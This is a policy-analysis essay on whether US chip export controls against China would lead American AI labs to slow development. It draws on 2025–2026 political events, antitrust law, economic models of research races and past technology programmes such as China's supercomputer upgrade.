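Trump and his advisers have cited both a close race and a large American lead as reasons to drop or delay executive orders on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said the model showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. In May 2026 Trump put off a new order on AI and cybersecurity because, he said, it might get in the way of America's lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an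 Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him as calling that lead "very substantial".

The order Trump put off would hardly have slowed the labs. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that it would have let labs voluntarily show new models to the government before release, with a 90-day window. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks, who had left his post by then, telephoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing. He reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American AI and give China the lead. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, but released a version of the order on 2 June.

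This is good evidence that a president can believe he is well ahead and still refuse to slow down at all. But the actual gap was a matter of months, so it doesn't settle what would happen if China were two years behind. The fear also isn't always a pretext. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with senior Biden officials "came back to China". Officials who say the same thing in private as in public probably believe it, and they might relax if the gap grew.

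Some writers think the American labs are creating the race they warn about. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, argued that China has neither the motive nor the will to race to AGI unless the US labs "succeed at manufacturing that race". Rendall and colleagues likewise think China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they urge Washington not to provoke China. A post on the AI Impacts blog distinguishes a situation in which each side gains by going faster whatever the other does from one in which both hurry only because they believe they are in a race. The two look alike from outside, but only the first would justify giving up on coordination.

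### Could one law bind the American labs?

Supporters of permitted slowing can accept much of this and still rely on Amodei's argument that one law can bind all the American labs, though not the Chinese ones. In his September essay, quoted by The American Conservative, he called regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

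A private agreement to slow down would be much riskier than a law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, written by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such deals, warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. If slowing down were the pact's only purpose, the court could hold it illegal without weighing its benefits, and a safety motive probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their timelines separately, but that wouldn't be an agreement to slow down. The deal Amodei imagined making with Hassabis would therefore carry serious legal risk.

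Critics from different political camps object to the antitrust waiver that Amodei has suggested. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, with rules that only rich, established companies could afford to meet.

A statute would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a limit set by Congress. It would also partly solve the commitment problem, since a lab can't withdraw from a law as it can from a pledge, though a later Congress could repeal it. But few of the laws under discussion would limit speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that state laws such as California's SB 53 are providing the core elements of a possible federal bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, according to Amodei, and a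 national version of that rule would leave them free to go as fast as they liked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal law explains in detail how it would override state laws, but gives far less detail on the thresholds and measurements that the rest of it depends on. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei went further in June and asked for government power to block dangerous models. That power could delay particular models without setting a general pace.

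Any law to slow the labs also has to overcome the argument that the United States must beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Some on the right support stricter rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of Trump's movement urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory, and that a faction around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the May order signed. But according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), when Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump answered that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". While Trump holds that view, a law to slow the labs would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses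 of Congress to override his veto.

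## The case against the controls: lost sales, a self-reliant China and less trust

Opponents of the controls want the United States to sell China more chips, but their two main reasons imply opposite effects on the speed of AI progress. They argue that lost Chinese sales leave American chip companies with less money for research, which would slow the American labs that depend on their chips. They also argue that the controls provoke a backlash that would make the AI race faster or harder to stop. In their view, Chinese companies learn to do more with fewer chips and build their own, and Beijing, convinced that Washington wants to contain it, becomes harder to bring into any agreement to slow down.

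### Lost sales and the next generation of chips

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, argues that losing sales in China leaves chip companies with less money to develop new chips. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) points out that the first chip of a new design costs billions of dollars and the millionth costs far less. Late sales therefore bring in a lot of profit, which companies can spend on designing the next generation. Closing the Chinese market reduces sales without lowering the cost of a new design. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* adds that the American market alone is too small to support this spending.

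ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates how much US chip firms would cut research spending if they lost sales in China. It multiplies the lost revenue by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue the industry spent on research in 2024. If US firms lost all their Chinese sales, their research spending would fall by nearly a quarter in the first year. ITIF calls this scenario hypothetical and describes the actual controls as limited. The scenario also covers every kind of chip, including memory for phones and sensors for electric cars.

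In the model, nobody else buys the chips that Chinese customers would have bought. That assumption may be reasonable for a chip in surplus but not for one with a waiting list. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that unmet demand was so large that the new limits on remote access would not affect the company's revenue, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). While the waiting list lasts, other customers buy the chips and Nvidia loses little of the money it would spend on research.

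CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending, patent filings and earnings calls of 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. The harm could still come later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, predicts that chip companies will feel the loss of research money over the next decade.

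Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, worries more about losing programmers than about one year's income. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that software written for one company's chips is expensive to move to another's. If Chinese labs design their open-weight models to run best on Huawei chips, people in other countries who use those models will have a reason to buy Huawei chips too. Patel replied that American labs already switch between suppliers, and that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

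Huang predicted that the controls would harm American chipmaking in the long term. He didn't claim that they had slowed American labs so far. He said that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else, and that Nvidia gives American labs the first chance to buy its newest chips.

Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it is losing the sales. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). Nvidia benefits from more buyers, but an American lab waiting for chips would rather have fewer competitors for them, so Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls is roughly the opposite of Nvidia's.

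ITIF and Huang treat a slower American chip industry as a harm. Someone who wants AI to slow down could accept their whole argument and support the controls for that reason.

### What a chip shortage does to Chinese labs

DeepSeek's January 2025 models are the best-known example used to argue that the controls have backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that labs with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use it efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find cheaper ways to train. On this argument, China will have both the efficient methods and the compute once it can make its own leading chips. Brookings therefore concluded that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI. It relied on DeepSeek's own account of its costs and acknowledged unconfirmed suggestions that the company had more compute than it disclosed.

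A chip shortage speeds China up overall only if the efficiency gains it prompts outweigh the loss of computing power. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that they do, because the same engineers could have run more experiments and trained larger models with more chips. DeepSeek's founder named the chip ban as his company's main problem. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". In the same article, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security explained that matching an existing model takes less compute every year, while surpassing the best one takes more. A lab short of chips can therefore stay close behind the leaders but will struggle to overtake them. Even Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which expects the controls to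 fail if the United States relies on them alone, accepts that they limit the compute Chinese companies have.

Huang weakened his own version of this argument. He told Patel that China already had abundant compute of the kind used to train Anthropic's Mythos model, but also that Chinese researchers write clever algorithms because they are short of compute. If China has all the compute it needs, the controls aren't causing a shortage that makes its researchers inventive.

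The argument that the controls push China to make its own chips is stronger, though the effect would take longer to appear. Huang said in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. The controls may have sped up China's effort to build a domestic chip industry, but Beijing was funding it long before 2022. ITIF itself lists large state investment funds from 2014 and 2019.

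Selling chips again has not ended China's push for self-reliance either. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Vanguard. Opponents of the controls can answer that China has good reason not to depend again on a supplier that has cut it off once. If so, the controls did lasting damage that lifting them now would not repair.

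### Does denial make a pause harder to agree?

Trust matters to this debate because the two countries would need it to agree to a joint pause, which would slow the leader without letting the rival overtake. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the controls rest on a belief that whoever first builds AGI will gain a decisive advantage. When Washington acts on that belief, Beijing has reason to adopt it too. Each government may then direct its chips to one or two favoured companies and refuse to discuss slowing down. A government that feared it was losing might attack the other's data centres. The essay proposes talks between the two countries on AGI, and suggests easing the controls on some technologies, such as chips for running trained models, to build confidence.

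Some advocates of an international pause also want to ease the controls, partly because they think a large American lead would make a pause harder to agree on. Chinese leaders often recall the century after the First Opium War, when foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China, so they are unlikely to sign an agreement that fixes their country in second place. A pause would therefore need the same ceiling for both sides, and the further ahead the United States is, the more it would give up by accepting one. If both agreed to stop at the current American level, the United States would have to wait about six months for China to catch up, or 18 months if the controls had widened the gap that far, assuming China advanced as fast as the United States had. These advocates suggest that the Soviet Union's rough parity with the United States in nuclear weapons may likewise have made arms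 treaties possible.

Amodei thinks the opposite, that evenly matched rivals can't risk being cautious. Near parity, each country gives up less by signing an agreement but may gain more by cheating on it, because a small secret advance would put it ahead. Parity therefore helps only if each country can detect the other's cheating, and selling chips to China would not by itself make cheating easier to detect.

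American behaviour in 2026 doesn't clearly favour either view. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China. But in September Trump himself cited the lead as a reason not to share technology or slow down. A large lead may make a president more willing to talk but less willing to make concessions.

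### How Beijing has responded

Chinese officials and state media describe American chip policy as containment. After Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026, China's Science and Technology Daily ran *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, in which Liang and Hu (2026) complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue.

China reacted to Amodei's September essay in much the same way, although the essay asked American labs to slow down too. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A senior Chinese security official had written the day before that "certain nations" were using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation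 elsewhere. The Global Times argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

A commentary in the state-run China Daily claimed that Amodei and his American supporters wanted "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also said that the two countries should cooperate on risks neither could manage alone, and it welcomed their planned AI safety talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

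These reactions support part of the trust argument. By asking for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, Amodei gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss both. But the reactions are weak evidence that Beijing would have agreed to slow down if he hadn't mentioned the controls. China would protest against the controls whatever it thought of a pause, because they limit its access to chips and it loses nothing by protesting. The two governments' actions that autumn are better evidence of whether Beijing would have agreed.

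### Talks that went on while the controls stood

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these discussions candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

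The United States was still refusing to sell China Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, so the controls don't rule out talks. But Washington had eased some of them. It had first allowed sales of the H20, a chip suited to running trained models, much as The Cairo Review had proposed. It had then allowed sales of the stronger H200. Opponents of the controls could argue that this easing led to the September agreement.

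November was a better test, because this time Washington tightened the controls just before a meeting. On 16 November it announced the rule on remote access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and said the American approach departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

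The talks have produced little so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said the United States would keep restricting chip sales. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement on human involvement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The scope of the incident channel is still unclear. Before the meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Neither The Straits Times nor VOA reported a separate round of the dialogue promised for November.

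Nothing in these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the September summit Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and estimated the American lead at a year or more. A joint pause needs a willing American government before it needs Chinese trust, and selling more chips to China would not make the American government willing. The controls could still make an agreement harder to reach under a later president, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they prevent one today.

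### Slower or faster, and when

Several opponents make both arguments in the same piece. ITIF wrote that the controls deprive American firms of the revenue they need for new products, and also that Washington is "hastening" China's ascent. The Cairo Review likewise argues that the controls shrink research budgets and make the race harder to stop. Both effects can occur, since one acts on American chip companies and the other on China and the two governments. But the first would slow the leader and the second would speed it up, so opponents who claim both need to say which is larger and when each would occur.

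In the earlier example, the leader gains 12 points a year. Suppose that alarm about a self-reliant China immediately adds two points a year to American labs' gains. Lost research money then reduces their annual gain by three points from the fourth year, when the chips it would have improved come out. After three years, the labs are six points ahead of where they would have been without the controls. That advantage then shrinks by one point a year, so they fall behind only after the ninth year. If the reduction is five points instead, they fall behind after the fifth. With invented numbers like these, an opponent could present almost any record of American progress as harm from the controls.

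The faster-race claim also depends on American labs responding to China and not mainly to one another. Opponents of the controls who think Chinese progress pushes American labs to move faster should therefore accept that controls would ease some of that pressure if they held China back.

How much the lost sales matter depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, published in February 2026, supported looser controls because AI progress seemed to have plateaued. It granted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, were only a few years away and required the best chips. By April Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and by September Amodei was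 calling for a slowdown because progress had sped up. If that pace continues, the loss of research money over a decade will affect American labs too late to slow them in the years that Amodei considers critical.

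## What economic models and company data say about close competition

Since the early 1980s, economists have used models of patent races to study whether a leader eases off when its nearest competitor falls behind. In these models, firms spend money on research, and the first to finish takes most or all of the reward. Most of the models have only two firms, and in several of those the leader does slow down when the follower is far behind. Adding a third competitor can remove this effect.

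### When the follower falls back

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each complete a fixed number of research steps. A firm can take zero, one or two steps in each period. Two steps in a period cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm with no competitor would take them one at a time. Each firm learns what the other did only after the period ends.

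Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100, and a single step costs 4 while a double step costs 9. If they are level with ten steps to go, both take double steps and finish in five periods, each spending 45 for an even chance of the prize. If one firm is two steps further back, it drops out, because even a double step would leave it behind a leader that is also moving. The leader then takes single steps and needs ten periods instead of five, which is an example of automatic slowing.

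The leader slows this much only because the follower gives up, since second place pays nothing and the follower has no way to get ahead. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, with luck determining who finished the first stage, a follower sometimes kept going in the hope of jumping ahead. Chinese labs have further reasons to keep going, since they have Beijing's support and can sell models that trail the best.

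Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached different answers in two models. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), which models a race without luck, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it in the first stage at most. If so, holding a rival back would have little effect on a leader already past that stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about how fast research would go. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap between them shrinks. Uncertainty gives the follower some chance of catching up, so the leader still has to worry about losing.

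Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, explained why a leader might react this way. Their two firms must each complete two stages of research, and each chooses how much to spend at every moment. A firm raises its effort until

c′(p) = W − V

Here p is a firm's chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, c′(p) is the cost of raising that chance slightly, W is the prize and V is the value of the firm's current position. Suppose the prize is 100, being a stage ahead is worth 70 and being level in the final stage is worth 45. A leader then gains 30 by winning, but would gain 55 once the follower drew level. This larger gain leads it to spend more, and its rival's extra effort pushes it to spend more still.

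Export controls change the rival's position but not the leader's, so the relevant comparison is between a leader with a distant rival and the same leader with a level one. This comparison implies that the leader works less hard when its rival is distant. But Grossman and Shapiro also found that firms tend to speed up as they approach the prize, because the reward is sooner. They called this the "pure progress" effect and contrasted it with the "diminished rivalry" effect of a follower falling back. In most of their simulations, a firm that took the lead spent more than before while its follower stayed in the race. If an AI lab speeds up as it nears the prize, any slowdown caused by its rival falling back might therefore not show up in its record.

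People in laboratory experiments follow these predictions only loosely. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded in the working-paper version that the evidence brought "only limited support to the theory". Kassab and Xie (2025) got results closer to the theory. Their subjects made the most effort when tied, less when leading and least when behind, and play moved towards the theoretical prediction in the second half of the sessions. Followers did not reliably outwork leaders in either experiment, but the results don't firmly establish how much a leader relaxes as its lead grows.

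### Escaping a level competitor

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied ordinary industries, where firms keep innovating after one of them succeeds. They wanted to explain why theory mostly predicted that competition would reduce innovation, while then-recent studies found that it increased it. They argued that a firm compares its profit after an innovation with its profit before it.

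In one economic model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm that is a step ahead earns 10. If two level firms avoid competing on price and earn 4 each, a firm gains 6 by pulling ahead. If they undercut each other until both earn nothing, it gains 10. Tougher competition reduces what level firms earn, so they innovate more to pull ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

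A follower has the opposite incentive, because tougher competition discourages it from innovating. It earns nothing while it is behind, and innovating only brings it level with the leader. Being level earns it 4 when level firms compete weakly and nothing when they compete hard, although it also gives the follower a chance to pull ahead later.

The overall relation depends on how much time industries spend in each condition. The table applies the model's formulas to an industry where a leader keeps half of its revenue as profit and a follower copies the leader's technology for free at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time.

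| Profit of a level firm, as a share of a leader's | Innovation rate of each level firm | Catch-up rate of a follower | Share of time spent level | All innovations per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (weak competition) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 0% (fierce competition) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.790 |

When competition is weak, firms stay level for long periods, so tougher competition mostly affects firms that want to escape their rivals by innovating. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead, and the gap then lasts until a discouraged follower catches up. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls in an inverted U, though with these numbers the curve is fairly flat.

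The leader in this model does no research because it can never get more than one step ahead. Aghion and colleagues assume, to keep the algebra simple, that whenever a leader innovates, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. As a result, the technological frontier advances only when the two firms are level.

In the model, making it harder for the follower to catch up slows the frontier. If the rate of free copying falls from 0.3 to 0.1 under fierce competition, level firms work harder because a lead lasts longer. But they are level only 20 percent of the time, down from 27 percent, and the frontier advances about 9 percent more slowly. This result gives only limited support to the idea that slowing is automatic, because it depends largely on the assumption that leaders coast. The model also limits a lead to one step, so it can't show what happens when a gap grows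 from six months to 18.

Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting peaked at margins of around 5 percent. Their fitted curve implies about a third fewer patents than at the peak in an industry with margins of 10 percent, and over 40 percent fewer in one with no margin.

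Innovation can also change competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives rivals out of the market. To isolate the effect of competition on innovation, the study used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and still found an inverted U. The inverted U also appeared when the researchers measured innovation by research spending, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

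The finding most relevant to AI is that industries whose firms had similar productivity patented more at any given level of competition, and had a steeper inverted U between competition and patenting. This fits the idea that close competitors push each other to innovate. But the data cover whole industries and don't identify which competitor pushes the others. A British industry with two equally productive firms and a distant third would count as fairly close, and the data can't show what would have happened if the third had fallen further behind.

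### When winning carelessly is dangerous

An AI race, unlike a patent race, might end in a catastrophe that also destroys the winner. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes this danger in its model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a fixed capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

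A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e measures how much a team minds losing, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety level until the follower is indifferent between the two:

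s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the result for a leader with a capability of 2 and a small or a large lead.

| Lead (Δ) | How much the follower minds losing (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |

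In the first two rows, the leader moves exactly as fast as the follower could at its most reckless. Holding the follower back by 0.4 slows the leader by 0.4 and halves the chance of disaster. This model supports Amodei's case more directly than any other. It also shows that a less hostile follower gives the leader more room to slow down, so a policy that widened the gap but made the rival more hostile could undo part of its benefit.

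In the economic model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because coming first is worth the same this year or in five years. Once it is sure of winning, it gains nothing by going faster. Real labs do gain from speed, because they earn money from each new AI model and pay interest on what they have borrowed to build data centres. Critics who say that nothing forces a leader to use its lead for caution are rejecting the assumption that timing doesn't matter.

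### When a wide lead discourages a pause

Drew Fudenberg returned to the subject in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents a model prompted by Amodei's September essay. In it, two firms can change speed at any time and earn profits throughout. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the best AI model gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

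If the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, racing forever is not a stable outcome, because even a selfish firm would rather slow down for a while than risk everything. At risk levels in between, both racing and pacing can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The gap matters most in that middle range. When the leader has reached the limit of what is safe and the follower is still behind, the leader can keep to the safe pace and wait for the follower to catch up, after which both keep to that pace, or it can race on and keep its lead. With the numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, their formulas make racing forever worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its current profit. Waiting is worth 0.370 if the lead is 0.1 units of capability, so the leader waits, but only 0.339 if the lead is 0.4 units, so it races.

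This conflicts with Amodei's argument. The leader gains from a pause mainly because the follower will also pace itself once the two are level. If the follower is further behind, the leader has to wait longer for that to happen, and it loses profit as its advantage shrinks. This supports the advocates of an international pause who think rough parity would make one easier to agree on.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that firms that also counted the harm to others would pace themselves more readily. So a government or lab that valued safety for its own sake might use a long lead as Amodei hopes.

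Pacing is even harder if firms see each other's models only after release. A firm that promised to pace can then build a lead in secret, and the longer it delays release, the more it gains before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help firms keep to a common pace. In a related 2024 study, Emery-Xu, Park and Robert Trager examined how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

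*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a bleaker result, in which players race and deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Its rivals treat coming second as an infinite loss, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only some profit. How much each side fears coming second can therefore matter as much as the gap between them.

### Two close labs and a distant one

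All the models so far have two competitors or assume that only the nearest competitor matters, but several American labs are close together at the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In this model, competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the share of compute each lab devoted to research.

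Gan's model produces the 69 months, but Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed. The scenario also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent instead, competition for the prize explains 44 percent of the extra risk from racing on average, down from 65 percent. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed 18 months.

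In Gan's model, a lab that restrains itself alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because the other two slow down only partly. Adding labs makes each one race harder, so removing a competitor should ease the race. But the model's labs are identical, and removing an equal competitor is a much bigger change than setting back one that is already behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* has a simple model that extends to a third, trailing lab. Suppose the leading American lab has a capability of 2, a second American lab has 1.95 and a Chinese lab has 1.7, and all three consider losing as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level can't exceed its lead over the second lab, so it chooses 0.05 and moves at a speed of 1.95. If export controls then cut the Chinese lab's capability to 1.4, the leader still chooses 0.05, because any more caution would let the second American lab win.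 The controls double the lead over China, from 0.3 to 0.6, without slowing the leader.

In that model, the fastest lab is certain to win. Gan instead assumes that arriving earlier only improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. For illustration, suppose each lab's chance is proportional to a weight that halves for every six months the lab trails the leader. The table shows how much the leader would raise its chance by arriving one month sooner.

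| Competitors | Chinese lab 6 months behind | Chinese lab 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and Chinese lab only | 2.5 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Leader, a second US lab one month behind, and Chinese lab | 2.8 percentage points | 2.9 percentage points |

Pushing the Chinese lab back cuts the reward for speed by more than half when there are only two competitors, but raises it slightly when a second American lab is close behind the first. Most of the Chinese lab's chance of winning passes to the two American labs, whose contest becomes almost even. The halving rate is invented, but the reason for the result is general. A lab gains most from extra speed when its chance of winning is near one half, so removing a weak third competitor can bring the leader closer to that point. Jockeys also seem to respond to their nearest competitors. Lynch (2005), in *The effort effects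 of prizes in the second half of tournaments*, found that riders in Arabian horse races went faster in the second half when their closest competitors were nearer.

Slowing the third lab can matter if the two American labs trust each other much more than either trusts China. Suppose the capabilities are again 2, 1.95 and 1.7, but the second American lab hardly minds losing to the first (e = 0.1), while the Chinese lab still has e = 1. The leader could choose a safety level as high as 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, before the second American lab would overtake it, but only 0.3 before the Chinese lab would, so the Chinese lab sets the leader's pace. Cutting the Chinese lab's capability to 1.4 raises that 0.3 limit to 0.6. The leader can then go up to 0.5, the limit set by the second American lab, and the leader's speed falls from 1.7 to 1.5.

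In his Davos remark, Amodei assumed this kind of trust between American labs. A law requiring them all to move at the same pace would have the same effect without that trust, because it would reduce the number of competitors from three back to two.

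## What past technology races show

Economic models differ on whether a leader reduces its effort when its rival falls further behind. Four American government programmes show what leaders have done in practice. Officials thought a rival was close during the supercomputing and long-range missile programmes. During the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes, they learned partway through that their rival was not close.

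### Supercomputers after the 2015 chip denial

Governments use supercomputers to simulate things they can't easily test, including nuclear weapons. China's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors, was the world's fastest supercomputer from June 2013. China planned to raise its speed in 2015 from 33 petaflops (33 million billion calculations a second) to more than 110, according to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*. When Intel told the US government about the plan, officials replied that it would need an export licence. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, and the refusal of Intel's licence became public in April, as The Register (2015) reported.

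The denial delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by at least two years. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017) reported that the upgrade, which replaced Intel's chip with a Chinese one, was only a quarter complete in September 2017. China still topped the ranking in June 2016 with a different machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which reached 93 petaflops using processors designed and made in China. TOP500, which compiles the ranking, wrote in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the embargo had probably not changed TaihuLight's timetable, because its builders already planned to use Chinese chips. But the embargo did prompt a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips. In slides for US government advisers in September 2016, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra summed up Chinese policy since the denial as "Anything but from the US" (Dongarra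 2016).

How close China was to the United States in supercomputing depends on the measure. In a 2012 assessment later released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2012), officials and industry representatives called the United States the world leader because of the size and variety of its machines and workforce. By 2016, China's TaihuLight supercomputer alone was faster than all the Department of Energy's computers combined. *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (NSA and DOE 2016) presents the conclusions of about 60 specialists who met that September to reassess the American position. They judged China a "near-peer" that could lead by 2020 and asked for a surge of government investment. Many of them worked for agencies, laboratories or companies that would receive the money. They also had good technical reasons for concern, because earlier Chinese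 machines had done little except run benchmarks, while TaihuLight was running advanced research programs.

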